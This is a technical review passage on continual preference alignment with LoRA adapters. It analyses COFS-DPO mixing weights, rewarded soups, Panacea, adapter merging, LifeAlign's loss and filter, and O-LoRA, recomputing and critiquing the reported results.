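COFS-DPO, the cross-domain extension of OFS-DPO, keeps one adapter from each domain and adds the two together at the end. Instead of training the model on stored examples, as replay does, it uses them to decide how much each adapter should count. For two domains, the procedure of Qi and colleagues has four steps:

1. Train a fast and a slow adapter on domain 1, keep the fast one and store a random sample of the pairs.
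2. Start both adapters for domain 2 from that fast adapter. Train them on domain 2, keep the new fast adapter and store a second sample.
3. Search for two mixing weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, each between 0 and 1, with which the combined adapters do best on the two samples.
4. Add the weighted updates to the frozen model and use this single model for every request.

Qi and colleagues don't say how they search for the two weights, which score they maximise or which values they found. Trying each weight from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 gives 81 combinations. With 500 stored pairs, a developer would have to score 81,000 answers, but wouldn't need to compute gradients. Tuning two weights is also much less likely to overfit a small memory than replay, which trains millions of parameters.

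### What the mixing weights multiply

Write $U_1$ for the first adapter's update, $B_1A_1$, and $U_2$ for the second's. Because training on domain 2 starts from the first adapter, $U_2$ already contains $U_1$. If $D$ is the change made during the second stage, then $U_2 = U_1 + D$ and

$$w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 = (w_1+w_2)\,U_1 + w_2D$$

Weights of 0.8 and 0.8 give $1.6\,U_1 + 0.8\,D$, which makes the first update 60 percent larger than it was after its own training, even though both weights are below 1. Weights that sum to 1 leave $U_1$ at its original size and scale only $D$, so the result lies on the straight line between the model after stage 1 and the model after stage 2. Weights of 0.3 and 0.7, for example, keep 70 percent of the second stage's change.

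The rewards follow the same pattern if the updates are small enough that their effects on log-probabilities add. The combined model then behaves roughly as if its reward were $(w_1+w_2)R_1 + w_2R_2$. When $w_2$ is close to 1, this is nearly the reward in Lou and colleagues' sequential method, $(1+a)R_1+R_2$, with $w_1$ corresponding to their constant $a$.

This algebra depends on where the second stage starts, which the paper describes in two ways. The algorithm in the appendix starts it from domain 1's fast adapter, but the main text says that training on domain 2 follows "after initializing the model", which could mean a fresh adapter. If so, $U_2$ would contain only what the model learned from domain 2, and weights of 0.8 and 0.8 would shrink both updates.

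The proof in the appendix assumes weights of $\beta$ and $1-\beta$ (here $\beta$ is a mixing weight, not the DPO constant), although the algorithm lets the two weights vary separately. The proof doesn't show that mixing helps, whether the weights are tied or separate. The theorem again gives only a lower bound on regret, and it defines regret by evaluating each domain with the model trained on that domain, so the bound doesn't apply to the combined model.

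Bhandari and colleagues' HH-RLHF results give an idea of what mixing would do to two domains that conflict. Harmlessness training moved the harmlessness margin by +0.925 and the helpfulness margin by −0.508. The helpfulness stage that followed moved them by −0.218 and +0.791. If these effects scale with the updates, the margins would be:

| Mixing weights $w_1$, $w_2$ | Harmlessness margin | Helpfulness margin |
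|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 (plain sequential training, measured) | 0.707 | 0.283 |
| 0.3, 0.7 (projected) | 0.772 | 0.046 |
| 0.8, 0.8 (projected) | 1.306 | −0.180 |

In this projection, every gain in harmlessness reduces helpfulness, because $U_1$ itself is bad for helpfulness. No weights in Qi and colleagues' range would even bring helpfulness back to 0.283. Mixing lets the developer adjust the trade-off after training with little compute, but it doesn't remove the conflict.

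A search that scores weights by the DPO loss favors large weights. For example, scaling a margin of 0.6 by 1.6 lowers the loss from 0.44 to 0.32, even though the order of the two answers hasn't changed. The stored pairs also come from the training data, where margins tend to be larger than on new pairs. It would be safer to choose the weights using pairs that neither stage trained on, limit the sum of the weights, and check the combined model's generated answers on a separate test set.

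### Adding updates or averaging their factors

Averaging the factors $B$ and $A$ of two adapters gives a different result from averaging their updates $BA$. For example, suppose each factor is a single number. An adapter with $B=2$ and $A=3$ has an update of 6, and one with $B=1$ and $A=-1$ has an update of −1. The average of the two updates is 2.5, but the averaged factors are 1.5 and 1, which give an update of 1.5.

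The difference comes from products of factors that never trained together:

$$\frac{B_1+B_2}{2}\cdot\frac{A_1+A_2}{2} = \frac{B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1}{4}$$

These cross-terms can cancel an update entirely. An adapter with factors 2 and 3 and one with factors −2 and −3 both produce an update of 6, but averaging their factors gives zero and zero, so the merged adapter has no effect. Larger adapters have the same problem because training can produce the same update from many different pairs of factors.

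This may partly explain a result in *Come Together, But Not Right Now* (2025), which trained two adapters on the same task from different random seeds and then interpolated their parameters. Accuracy fell to 39 percent with ordinary LoRA, compared with 79 percent with a training method designed to make adapters easier to combine. Conflict between tasks can't explain the drop, since both adapters learned the same one.

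One remedy is to rotate the factors into matching positions before averaging them, as *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) does with adapters trained on preferences. A simpler one is to concatenate the factors instead of averaging them. Placing $w_1B_1$ and $w_2B_2$ side by side, and $A_1$ above $A_2$, gives one adapter of twice the rank whose product is exactly $w_1B_1A_1 + w_2B_2A_2$. *LoRI* (2025), which proposes adapters meant to interfere less with one another, found that concatenation worked slightly better than linear merging and attributed the difference to the cross-terms.

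Read literally, Qi and colleagues' formula applies the weights to each adapter's two factors separately, rather than to their product, the full update. If the second adapter starts from the first, this makes little difference when the weights sum to 1, because the two adapters' factors are still similar. But with weights of 0.8 and 0.8, both of the first adapter's factors are multiplied by 1.6, so its update is multiplied by 2.56 instead of 1.6. Anyone reimplementing the method can avoid this by computing each adapter's full update before applying the weights.

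### COFS-DPO's results on two domains

Qi and colleagues tested the method on the CPPO split of Reddit summaries, with relationship posts as domain 1 and all other topics as domain 2. The table shows the scoring model's average scores over five trials with rank-16 adapters.

| Model and method | Domain 1 after stage 1 | Domain 1 at the end | Domain 2 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, DPO | 5.750 | 5.773 | 4.785 |
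| GPT-2 Small, CPPO | 5.059 | 5.410 | 4.629 |
| GPT-2 Small, COFS-DPO | 5.756 | 6.398 | 5.641 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 5.809 | 5.816 | 5.473 |
| Llama 3 8B, CPPO | 5.121 | 5.449 | 5.318 |
| Llama 3 8B, COFS-DPO | 5.867 | 7.285 | 7.094 |

COFS-DPO has the highest final scores on both domains by a wide margin. Its score forgetting ratio on domain 1 was −0.642 for GPT-2 Small and −1.418 for Llama 3, or −0.614 and −1.613 respectively at rank 256. Qi and colleagues present these values as evidence of memory retention. But plain DPO didn't forget on this test either, so COFS-DPO increased the gain on domain 1 rather than preventing a loss.

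The source of COFS-DPO's gain is unclear. Fast-slow training alone made almost no difference in the first stage, where COFS-DPO led DPO by 0.006 with GPT-2 Small and 0.058 with Llama 3, both far less than the spread between trials. Nearly all of the advantage appeared after the model had trained on domain 2 and the two adapters had been combined. The effects of these two steps can't be separated because the table has no scores for the second fast adapter before mixing. It also lacks scores for two plain DPO adapters mixed in the same way, which would show whether the slower adapter is needed.

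Mixing may have helped by enlarging an update that had been too small. The adapters' learning rates were at least 50 times lower than the rate in Bhandari and colleagues' experiments, and plain DPO's second stage barely changed the score on domain 1. Both domains also reward the same kind of summary, so a larger $U_1$ could well improve both. If this is right, multiplying a single plain DPO adapter by 1.5 or 2, or training it for longer, should give a similar gain. Qi and colleagues didn't run this comparison, and without their mixing weights the explanation remains a guess.

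They did vary the number of stored pairs, again with GPT-2 Small. The numbers are totals for both domains.

| Stored pairs | Domain 1 at the end | Domain 2 at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.988 | 5.156 |
| 200 | 6.180 | 5.340 |
| 500 | 6.398 | 5.641 |
| 1,000 | 6.367 | 5.590 |
| 2,000 | 6.312 | 5.605 |

Five hundred pairs gave the best scores on both domains, though the differences from 500 upwards are smaller than the spread between trials in the main experiment. Using more data to choose two numbers should not lower the scores, so the slight decline is probably noise. (The score forgetting ratio printed for 2,000 pairs, −0.641, is inconsistent with the rest of its row. The other four rows imply a first-stage score of 5.746, which would make the ratio −0.566.) Even with 100 pairs, the method beat plain DPO on both domains. However, DPO had no stored pairs, so DPO with replay of the same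 500 would have been a fairer comparison.

The method should extend to more domains, but the weights become harder to interpret. If each adapter starts from the previous one, the first domain's update is multiplied by $w_1+w_2+w_3$ after three stages. Three weights of 0.8 would multiply the first, second and third updates by 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8. The grid also grows from 81 combinations for two domains to 729 for three and 59,049 for five.

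### Rewarded soups

An older method starts every adapter from the same model, so no adapter's update includes another's. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) trained one copy of a model for each reward, then averaged the copies' parameters using mixing weights that sum to 1. The developer can choose the mixing weights after training by testing different mixes on validation examples.

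The method depends on an empirical regularity called linear mode connectivity. For each reward $R_k$ (here the score of a whole model), Rame and colleagues expect the mixed model to do at least as well as the mixture of the separate models' scores:

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i w_i\theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i w_i\,R_k(\theta_i)$$

This isn't guaranteed for a neural network, but it tends to hold when all copies start from the same pretrained model and stay close to it. Rame and colleagues prove an approximate version only for a simplified, quadratic reward.

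Their language experiments used LLaMA-7B with LoRA adapters and reinforcement learning. For summaries, one reward model judged completeness and the other factual accuracy. The soups scored better on this pair of rewards than a straight line between the two specialists would predict. Their results were close to those of models trained on weighted sums of the rewards, a method that needs a new training run for every weighting. The area between each method's results and an ideal point, where smaller is better, was 0.367 for the soups and 0.340 for the weighted-sum models on news articles, and 1.176 and 1.186 on Reddit posts. Rame and colleagues also averaged four adapters for a chat assistant, but all four reward models judged whether an answer was adequate, so this was an easy test of conflicting preferences.

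Soups are more practical than sequential training for a developer who adds domains over time. The developer trains a separate adapter for each new domain, starting from the original model, and leaves the earlier adapters unchanged. The order of the domains doesn't matter, and if a preference is later reversed, the developer can remove its adapter from the soup.

Averaging adapters weakens the effect of each one. Rame and colleagues argue that averaging nearby parameters approximates averaging the models' predictions. If that also holds for log-probabilities, an equal mix of two DPO models approximates a policy with the reward $(R_1+R_2)/2$, half of what sequential DPO would ideally reach. With ten domains, each reward would count for a tenth. Based on the margins in Bhandari and colleagues' separate HH-RLHF runs, an equal mix would have a harmlessness margin of about 0.28 and a helpfulness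 margin of about 0.11. Adding both updates at full size would give 0.56 and 0.22, still less than sequential training achieved with harmlessness first.

Adding updates at full size avoids the dilution but moves the model further from the original, where the assumption that their effects are small and additive may fail. The sum of the weights is therefore worth testing separately. Rame and colleagues fix it at 1, while COFS-DPO's algorithm allows sums up to 2.

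### One adapter with adjustable preferences

Soups never train a mixed model, so nothing corrects a mix that works badly. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, instead train one adapter on many mixtures from the start. They write the update to a weight matrix as a sum of simple rank-one pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{8}\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^\top + s\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i\,u_{8+i}v_{8+i}^\top$$

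The vectors $u$ and $v$ are trainable. The first eight pieces have learned strengths $\sigma_i$ and represent what all objectives share. Each of the $m$ objectives also has its own piece, with a strength equal to the objective's importance $p_i$ times a learned scale $s$. At every training step, Zhong and colleagues draw the importances at random and use them both in the adapter and as weights on the objectives' losses. A user can later set 70 percent helpfulness and 30 percent harmlessness without further training.

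Zhong and colleagues compared the method with rewarded soups by measuring the volume of outcomes that each set of models covers, with a larger volume being better. With DPO, the method had a small advantage. On helpfulness and harmlessness, it scored 0.322 against 0.319 for rewarded soups with one Llama model and 0.337 against 0.318 with another. When conciseness was added as a third objective, the scores were 0.177 and 0.171. With supervised fine-tuning on chat styles such as humorous, formal and concise, the relative gap was large and grew with the number of objectives, from 0.50 against 0.29 for three to 0.12 against 0.01 for ten. In a three-objective experiment with reinforcement learning, most of the soups clustered in one corner of the range, so changing the mixing weights barely changed the model's behaviour.

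Panacea needs the data for all objectives at once, which makes it a form of joint training. To add a domain, the developer has to add a component and train again, which can erode what the shared components learned earlier, as with any other adapter. Panacea suits a developer who still has the old preference pairs and wants to decide later how to prioritize the objectives.

### Choosing adapters for each request

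Routing keeps the adapters separate and chooses which to use for each request. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) selects the 20 most relevant adapters for each input and weights them by relevance, so unrelated ones contribute almost nothing. The paper argues that this causes less interference than a fixed average and reports stable performance on tasks such as translation and question answering.

In those tasks, the input shows which adapter to use, but this is not always true of preferences. A router can tell a legal question from a medical one and pick the matching adapter. If two domains have the same kinds of prompts but different criteria, as with HelpSteer2's verbosity and coherence, the prompt doesn't show which adapter to use. Harmlessness is harder still, because a dangerous request may look like an ordinary one, and a routing error would remove the safety training when the model needs it.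 A developer could keep the harmlessness adapter on for every request and route only between the others, but would then have to test how it interacts with each of them.

### Tests with more than two domains

In recent experiments with four or five adapters, merging often improved the average score but damaged a particular ability. The most relevant experiment is in *MAPES* (Kim and Lee, 2026). *MAPES* divided UltraFeedback's preference pairs among four values (instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness) by assigning each pair to the value on which its two answers differed most. It then trained one LoRA adapter per value with DPO and averaged the four adapters, as in rewarded soups. The average scores below cover five preference benchmarks, including IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions.

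| Model | Average: original | Average: one DPO run | Average: four merged adapters | IFEval: original | IFEval: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36.51 | 38.10 | 39.20 | 35.92 | 34.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41.18 | 42.28 | 46.36 | 39.74 | 34.94 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 34.46 | 39.26 | 40.17 | 36.60 | 33.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.24 | 42.86 | 44.48 | 28.53 | 35.67 |

The merged models had a higher average score than ordinary DPO in all four cases, with three quarters as many training updates. But three of the four followed instructions less well than before any preference training, even though one of the merged adapters had been trained specifically for instruction following.

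Kim and Lee's own method keeps only the largest fifth of each adapter's changes, resolves conflicts of sign between adapters, and gives more weight to changes in the direction that improves the adapter's own value. It then trains the merged model further with DPO and a penalty for departing from the four specialists' combined predictions. This raised the averages to between 43.38 and 49.02, but their controls show that the ordinary DPO after the merge accounts for most of the recovery. A developer can add a short DPO run on pairs from all domains to any merging method, though this requires the old pairs, so the procedure is partly replay. On Llama 3.2 3B, IFEval still ended at 34.38, below the original 36.60.

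Kim and Lee motivate their method partly with the finding that the four values' gradients disagree in sign on about 71 percent of the parameters they examined. If that figure counts every parameter on which the four signs are not all the same, it is lower than chance, because four random gradients would disagree on 87.5 percent. The average cosine between the gradients was +0.51, so they mostly pointed in similar directions.

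In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) directly compared merging models with training on mixed data. They used DPO to train five full models, without adapters, on data labelled for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness or two of these together. The table shows the average relative gain over the starting model across the three qualities.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
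| Best data mixture | +10.16% | +1.53% |
| Rewarded soup | +9.60% | −0.16% |
| Task arithmetic | +2.83% | +0.60% |
| TIES | +0.49% | +0.99% |
| Yang and colleagues' method | +14.97% | +3.36% |

Task arithmetic scales the updates by a common factor and adds them, while TIES drops small changes and resolves sign conflicts before merging. Yang and colleagues' own method splits each update into its main directions, makes the directions from different models orthogonal, and gives less weight to changes that look like noise. This method did best on both models, and the simpler methods did no better than a good data mixture.

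The averages are less impressive because the gains were uneven. More than three quarters of the method's gain on Llama came from harmlessness, mainly because the score on one refusal benchmark rose from 26.97 to 69.27. On Mistral, every merged model scored lower on honesty than the starting model, which scored 62.17, although the specialist model trained for honesty had reached 65.20.

Yang and colleagues also ran DPO in three successive stages and merged the resulting models, measuring each update relative to the original model. They report that the merged model did better on all three qualities than the model from the last stage. This is the closest independent support for COFS-DPO's final step. By the same algebra, measuring updates this way counts the early stages several times, so part of the benefit could again come from a larger total update.

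Two further experiments suggest that merging adapters can harm safety or reasoning abilities more than it harms the average ability. In *LoRI*, directly merging ordinary adapters for language understanding, mathematics, code and safety caused large losses, particularly in code and safety. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) merged four adapters into Llama 3.1 8B one after another. Accuracy fell from 70.7 to 60.3 percent on the arithmetic test GSM8K and from 62.8 to 44.5 percent on the programming test HumanEval, but hardly changed on a harder mathematics test. Halving the updates before adding them kept GSM8K accuracy within the margin of error. When one of the four adapters was defective, the loss on GSM8K rose from 10.5 to 21.7 points, which is a reason to test every adapter alone before merging it.

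When data for all domains is available, training a single adapter jointly may still work better than merging separate ones. *Co-Adaptive Multi-Task LoRA* (2026) trained five adapters on separate domains and merged them in three ways, including averaging. All three merged adapters performed worse than the paper's jointly trained adapter.

Adapters trained with DPO may be easier to merge than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) added together the updates for helpfulness and harmlessness in GPT-2 Medium, using a shared scale chosen on validation data. Merging lowered the DPO models' scores on the two tasks by 0.027 and 0.026, and the supervised models' scores by 0.110 and 0.102. The experiment covered only one small model and two domains, but it suggests that results about supervised adapters, such as those for code and mathematics,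 may not apply directly to preference adapters.

Merging can also fail because the adapters' updates differ in size. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) traces poor merging of LoRA adapters mainly to large differences in parameter magnitude, and separates each update's size from its direction before combining them. In Bhandari and colleagues' PKU-SafeRLHF runs, the average margin after the first stage was more than 20 times as large for harmlessness as for helpfulness. If the updates differ similarly in size, equal mixing weights would give the two domains very unequal influence.

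*From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) found that longer training made adapters merge worse, and that the effect was stronger than with full fine-tuning. Merged T5 models did best when each adapter had trained for only 64 to 512 steps, depending on the merging method, and higher ranks reduced the damage. The experiments did not use preference tasks, but the problem might also affect COFS-DPO, because its chasing term keeps widening margins after the ordinary DPO loss has almost stopped doing so. The adapter that scores best on its own domain may not be the best one to combine, so a developer should save several checkpoints from each stage and compare them after merging.

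## Filtering an adapter update before adding it to the model

A developer can filter each new adapter update before adding it to the model, removing the parts most likely to damage earlier preferences, whereas a mixing weight scales the whole update up or down. At each stage, LifeAlign (Li et al., AAAI proceedings, March 2026) trains an adapter on new and stored preference pairs with a modified DPO loss, filters the resulting update, and adds what remains to the model. The related methods O-LoRA and OrthAlign restrict the update during training instead.

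### A loss that gives learned pairs less weight

LifeAlign multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a gate that depends on the pair's reward margin $m$:

$$L = -\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)^2\log\sigma(m)$$

φ-DPO uses the same factor when its $\gamma$ is 2. The gate is about 0.91 at a margin of −3, 0.25 at 0 and 0.002 at 3. Li and colleagues state that it stays close to 1 for pairs with a negative margin, which would make the loss nearly the same as DPO's. That is roughly right at −3, but just below zero the gate is only about a quarter.

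Raising the margin lowers the gate as well as the DPO loss, so both contribute to the gradient. With $s=\sigma(m)$, the product rule gives

$$\frac{dL}{dm} = -(1-s)^2\big[(1-s)-2s\log s\big]$$

whereas DPO's derivative is $-(1-s)$. The table compares the sizes of the two derivatives.

| Margin | Gate | Gradient weight, LifeAlign | Gradient weight, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 0.95 |
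| −1 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.0003 | 0.05 |

LifeAlign gives a pair slightly more weight than DPO does when the pair's margin is below about −0.9, and less weight when it is above. With AdamW, the relative weights of the pairs matter most. A pair at a margin of 0 counts about 11 times as much as a pair at 3 in DPO, and about 950 times as much in LifeAlign. The chasing term in OFS-DPO has the opposite effect.

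As in φ-DPO, the gate slows the growth of margins on stored pairs, but it also weakens the protection that replay gives. A stored pair with a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.05 from the start under DPO, but under LifeAlign it reaches that weight only after training on the new domain has pushed its margin down to about 1. Mislabeled pairs are another risk, because they keep a high weight for as long as the model's ranking contradicts the label.

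The gate can distinguish well-learned old pairs from new ones only if the reference model stays the same across stages. If each stage used the previous stage's model as its reference, every pair, old or new, would start with a margin of 0 and a gate of 0.25. Li and colleagues refer to an "unadapted reference model", which suggests the original model. This matters when reimplementing the loss, because many training scripts for sequential DPO reset the reference.

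The stored pairs come from a fixed-size buffer. After each stage, LifeAlign adds 20 percent of the new domain's pairs to the buffer and, if it is full, deletes the oldest. Before the next stage, it shuffles the whole buffer into the new data. If each domain had 5,000 pairs and the buffer held 3,000, the buffer would be full after three stages, and the fourth would replace all the pairs from the first domain. A developer who trains on safety first would lose the safety pairs first, so reserving a share of the buffer for each domain would be better.

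### Removing weak directions and shrinking the overlap

The filter starts with a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each with its own direction and a strength called a singular value. The square of a singular value is that piece's energy. Starting with the strongest, LifeAlign keeps the fewest pieces needed to hold at least 90 percent of the total energy and drops the rest. If the singular values are 4, 2, 1 and 1, the energies are 16, 4, 1 and 1. The two strongest pieces hold 20 of 22, or 91 percent, so LifeAlign keeps those two.

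Li and colleagues regard the weak pieces as noise and cite the Eckart-Young-Mirsky theorem. The theorem proves that the kept part is the closest possible matrix of its rank, but not that the dropped part is noise. A weak piece could hold a rare but important behaviour, such as refusing an unusual kind of dangerous request. The dropped part can also be fairly large. If it holds 10 percent of the energy, its norm is about 32 percent of the whole update's norm.

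LifeAlign then flattens the cleaned update into one long vector $v$ and compares it with the filtered updates from earlier stages. It splits $v$ into a part $v_{\parallel}$ that lies in the span of the earlier updates, meaning all their weighted sums, and a part $v_{\perp}$ at right angles to them. Only the overlapping part shrinks:

$$v_{\mathrm{new}} = v_{\perp} + \lambda\,v_{\parallel}$$

Li and colleagues use a shrink factor $\lambda$ of 0.5. They add the result to the model and store it for comparison in later stages.

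For example, suppose the earlier update was (2, 0) and the new one is (−3, 4). The overlapping part of the new update is (−3, 0) and the perpendicular part is (0, 4). Filtering halves the overlapping part, so the filtered update is (−1.5, 4). Adding it to the earlier update gives (0.5, 4). Adding the unfiltered update would have given (−1, 4), reversing the sign of the first coordinate.

LifeAlign filters the changes to the adapter's two factors separately. As with averaging adapters, this differs from filtering the product of the factors, which is what gets added to the model. Two training stages can therefore change the factors in perpendicular directions and still make overlapping updates to the model.

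The paper's explanation of $\lambda$ contradicts its formula. Li and colleagues write that a low value preserves too little earlier knowledge and a high value restricts new learning too much. In the formula, however, a value of 0 removes the whole overlap and a value of 1 leaves the update unchanged, so a developer who wants more filtering has to lower $\lambda$.

### Does overlap mean conflict?

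Overlap between updates can come from shared learning, but the filter treats all of it as harmful to earlier preferences. If the new update in the example were (3, 4), its first coordinate would reinforce the earlier update. LifeAlign would still halve that coordinate and end at (3.5, 4) instead of (5, 4). Shrinking the overlap only when it points against the earlier updates would avoid this, though the sign of the overlap alone doesn't show whether an answer gets better or worse.

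Li and colleagues' results suggest that some of the overlap is useful. They tried values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, and halving the overlap worked better than removing it completely ($\lambda = 0$). If all of the overlap were harmful, removing it completely should have worked best.

Updates at right angles to each other can still interfere. If the vectors in the example are rows of a weight matrix and an old prompt gives that layer the input (1, 0.5), the earlier update (2, 0) contributes 2 × 1 = 2 to the output. The perpendicular part of the new update, (0, 4), adds 4 × 0.5 = 2, which doubles the contribution. *Learning Attentional Mixture of LoRAs for Language Model Continual Learning* (2024) makes the same argument for whole matrices. To leave an old answer unchanged, a new update has to add nothing to the layer's output for the old prompt, and being perpendicular to the old update doesn't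 guarantee that.

There may also be little overlap to remove. In Bhandari and colleagues' runs, the cosine between the second stage's update and the first adapter stayed within 0.007 of zero. At a cosine of 0.007, the part of the update in the old direction is 0.7 percent as long as the whole update, so halving that part changes the update by 0.35 percent of its length. Random starting values probably dominated their measurement, so it is only a rough guide. However, a count of dimensions also suggests little overlap. A 4,096 × 8 factor flattens into a vector of 32,768 numbers, and five earlier updates span at most five dimensions of that space. On average, those five dimensions would contain about 0.015 percent of a random update's squared length.

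Real updates aren't random, and several preference datasets may teach the same formatting or the same way of refusing, which would make their updates overlap. The better results at $\lambda=0.5$ also suggest that the overlap in LifeAlign's experiments was large enough to matter. A developer can measure the overlap for a given sequence by calculating the share of a new update's energy that lies in the span of the old ones. If that share is a small fraction of a percent, the projection will hardly change the model, and any benefit must come from dropping the weak directions.

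### LifeAlign's results on six domains

Li and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B-Instruct on their six datasets, from instruction following to truthfulness, and had DeepSeek-V3 judge the answers. They compared LifeAlign with plain replay, with CPPO, with EWC, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier domains, and with GEM, which adjusts gradients that conflict with stored examples. The replay baseline stored up to 3,000 examples and drew 20 percent of each stage's training data from them.

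| Method | Mean final score | Backward transfer | Mean score right after each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 39.72 | −9.21 | 49.3 |
| GEM | 45.15 | −10.47 | 51.0 |
| CPPO | 46.05 | −10.20 | 51.7 |
| EWC | 46.15 | −11.82 | 56.2 |
| O-LoRA | 48.66 | −18.28 | 64.6 |
| Replay | 49.11 | −6.66 | 52.6 |
| LifeAlign | 57.42 | +1.31 | 52.9 |
| One model per domain | 54.84 | | 51.9 |
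| Joint training | 57.01 | | |

The last column covers the first five domains and is calculated from their final scores and the backward transfer. Right after each stage, LifeAlign did about as well as replay, so it didn't avoid forgetting by learning less. It then kept what it had learned and ended level with joint training.

O-LoRA's figures look wrong. They imply that its model averaged 64.6 right after each stage, almost 13 points more than models that trained on one domain alone. Its reported forgetting is therefore unreliable. (The main results also give its final ROUGE-L score as 6.83, but the scores for the six domains average 16.83. With that correction, its mean over all three measures rises from 23.50 to 26.83, which puts it ahead of EWC, GEM and CPPO.)

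About two thirds of LifeAlign's lead over replay came from two domains. Its final score was 46.54 on the helpful part of HH-RLHF, against 31.83 for replay, and 64.74 on Safe-RLHF, against 46.98. On the harmless part of HH-RLHF, its lead was smaller, at 54.38 against 47.88, and EWC scored higher than both, at 61.81. LifeAlign's average therefore doesn't show that it is the best method for protecting an early safety stage.

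LifeAlign's lead over replay also depended on the model. It was 8.3 points with Qwen, 3.5 with Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and only 0.7 with Mistral 7B. LifeAlign still forgot a little with Mistral, where its backward transfer was −1.74. Reversing the domain order with Qwen made less difference. LifeAlign's backward transfer was then +0.51, compared with −3.41 for replay and −5.64 for CPPO.

To see which part of the method helped, Li and colleagues tested all four combinations of the new loss and the filter, with each on or off. With both off, the scores were almost the same as the replay baseline's, so all four runs almost certainly used the replay buffer.

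| Training on Qwen | Final score, model judge | Backward transfer, model judge | Final score, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 39.72 | −9.21 | 15.76 |
| Replay with DPO | 49.11 | −7.02 | 24.52 |
| Replay with the new loss | 51.83 | −4.47 | 26.26 |
| Replay with DPO and the filter | 55.63 | −0.01 | 25.89 |
| Replay with the new loss and the filter | 57.42 | +1.31 | 26.43 |

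When scored by the model judge, LifeAlign gained 17.7 points over plain sequential training, and replay accounts for 9.4 of them. The filter contributed more than the new loss by this measure but less by ROUGE-L, where adding the filter to the new loss gained only 0.17 points. The results don't include the spread between seeds, so small differences such as this one may be noise.

In the ablation, Li and colleagues turned the removal of weak directions and the shrinking of the overlap on or off together, but they also varied the setting for each step while holding the other fixed. Scores were highest when the filter kept 90 percent of the energy and halved the overlap. They were lower when it kept all the energy or did not shrink the overlap, so both steps seem to help. Li and colleagues did not test the filter without replay in the ablation, and they leave a replay-free version to future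 work.

The results are also harder to interpret because Li and colleagues' published code includes supervised fine-tuning in every stage, so the filter may be repairing damage from that fine-tuning as well as from DPO. A developer who runs plain sequential DPO may not get the same gain. None of the tests measured margins on held-out preference pairs, which would show more directly whether an earlier preference survived.

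### Keeping new adapters orthogonal during training

LifeAlign filters an update after training has finished. O-LoRA, short for orthogonal low-rank adaptation, tries to prevent the overlap from forming. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, train a new adapter for each task, while all earlier adapters stay frozen but active. They add a penalty to the loss:

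$$L_t = L_{\mathrm{new}} + \lambda_1\sum_{i<t}\big\|A_iA_t^{\top}\big\|^2$$

Here $A_t$ is the factor that reads the layer's input in adapter $t$, and the squared norm adds up the squares of all entries. The penalty is zero when every row of the new factor is perpendicular to every row of the old ones. (Wang and colleagues write the adapter as $AB$ instead of $BA$, but later papers also describe the penalty as acting on the input side.)

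Penalizing overlap between the old and new rows of $A$ has a better rationale than comparing flattened updates. Training adds multiples of the inputs to the rows of $A$, so the old rows partly record the old task's inputs. If the new rows are perpendicular to an old input, the new adapter adds nothing to the layer's output for it, whatever $B$ contains. But a few rows can't cover all old inputs, and the rows also contain random starting values. *Latent-LoRA* (2026) points out that the penalty leaves $B$ unconstrained. An input with components along both sets of rows activates both adapters, whose outputs can then interfere.

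Wang and colleagues tested O-LoRA on text classification with the T5-large model. The figures are the average accuracy over all tasks after training on the last task in the sequence.

| Method | Short sequences | Sequences of 15 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter trained throughout | 43.7 | 1.6 |
| A new adapter per task, no penalty | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| Joint training | 80.0 | 76.5 |

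Most of the improvement over a single adapter came from freezing the old adapters and adding new ones. The penalty added 9.4 points on the short sequences. Its effect on the long sequences is harder to isolate because Wang and colleagues set its strength separately for some of those tasks and also used a second penalty. O-LoRA's penalty also helped preserve abilities outside the sequence. A LLaMA-7B model scored 37.5 percent on the knowledge test MMLU before training on the classification tasks. Afterward, it scored 33.6 percent with O-LoRA and 28.6 percent with new adapters alone, where guessing gives 25 percent.

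Later tests found less benefit from the penalty. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, with and without the penalty. The penalty reduced the average overlap between adapters from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 0 means orthogonal and 1 means identical. Over three runs, accuracy on questions that required the model to use earlier facts was 46.7 percent with the penalty and 44.4 percent without it. Merging each adapter into the model before training the next gave 45.6 percent. Even without the penalty, the adapters barely overlapped, yet the model got more than half of these questions wrong.

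Varying the training examples made a far larger difference. When O'Neill and colleagues trained the model on repeated copies of one statement per fact, it correctly answered 1 percent of questions about earlier facts by the end of training. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46 percent. A further experiment changed the examples for earlier and later facts separately. Using varied rather than repeated examples for the later facts raised retention of an earlier fact by 37.6 points, while making the same change for the earlier fact itself had no clear effect. The experiments tested facts rather than preferences, but the results suggest trying more varied answers in the new domain before constraining the geometry of its update.

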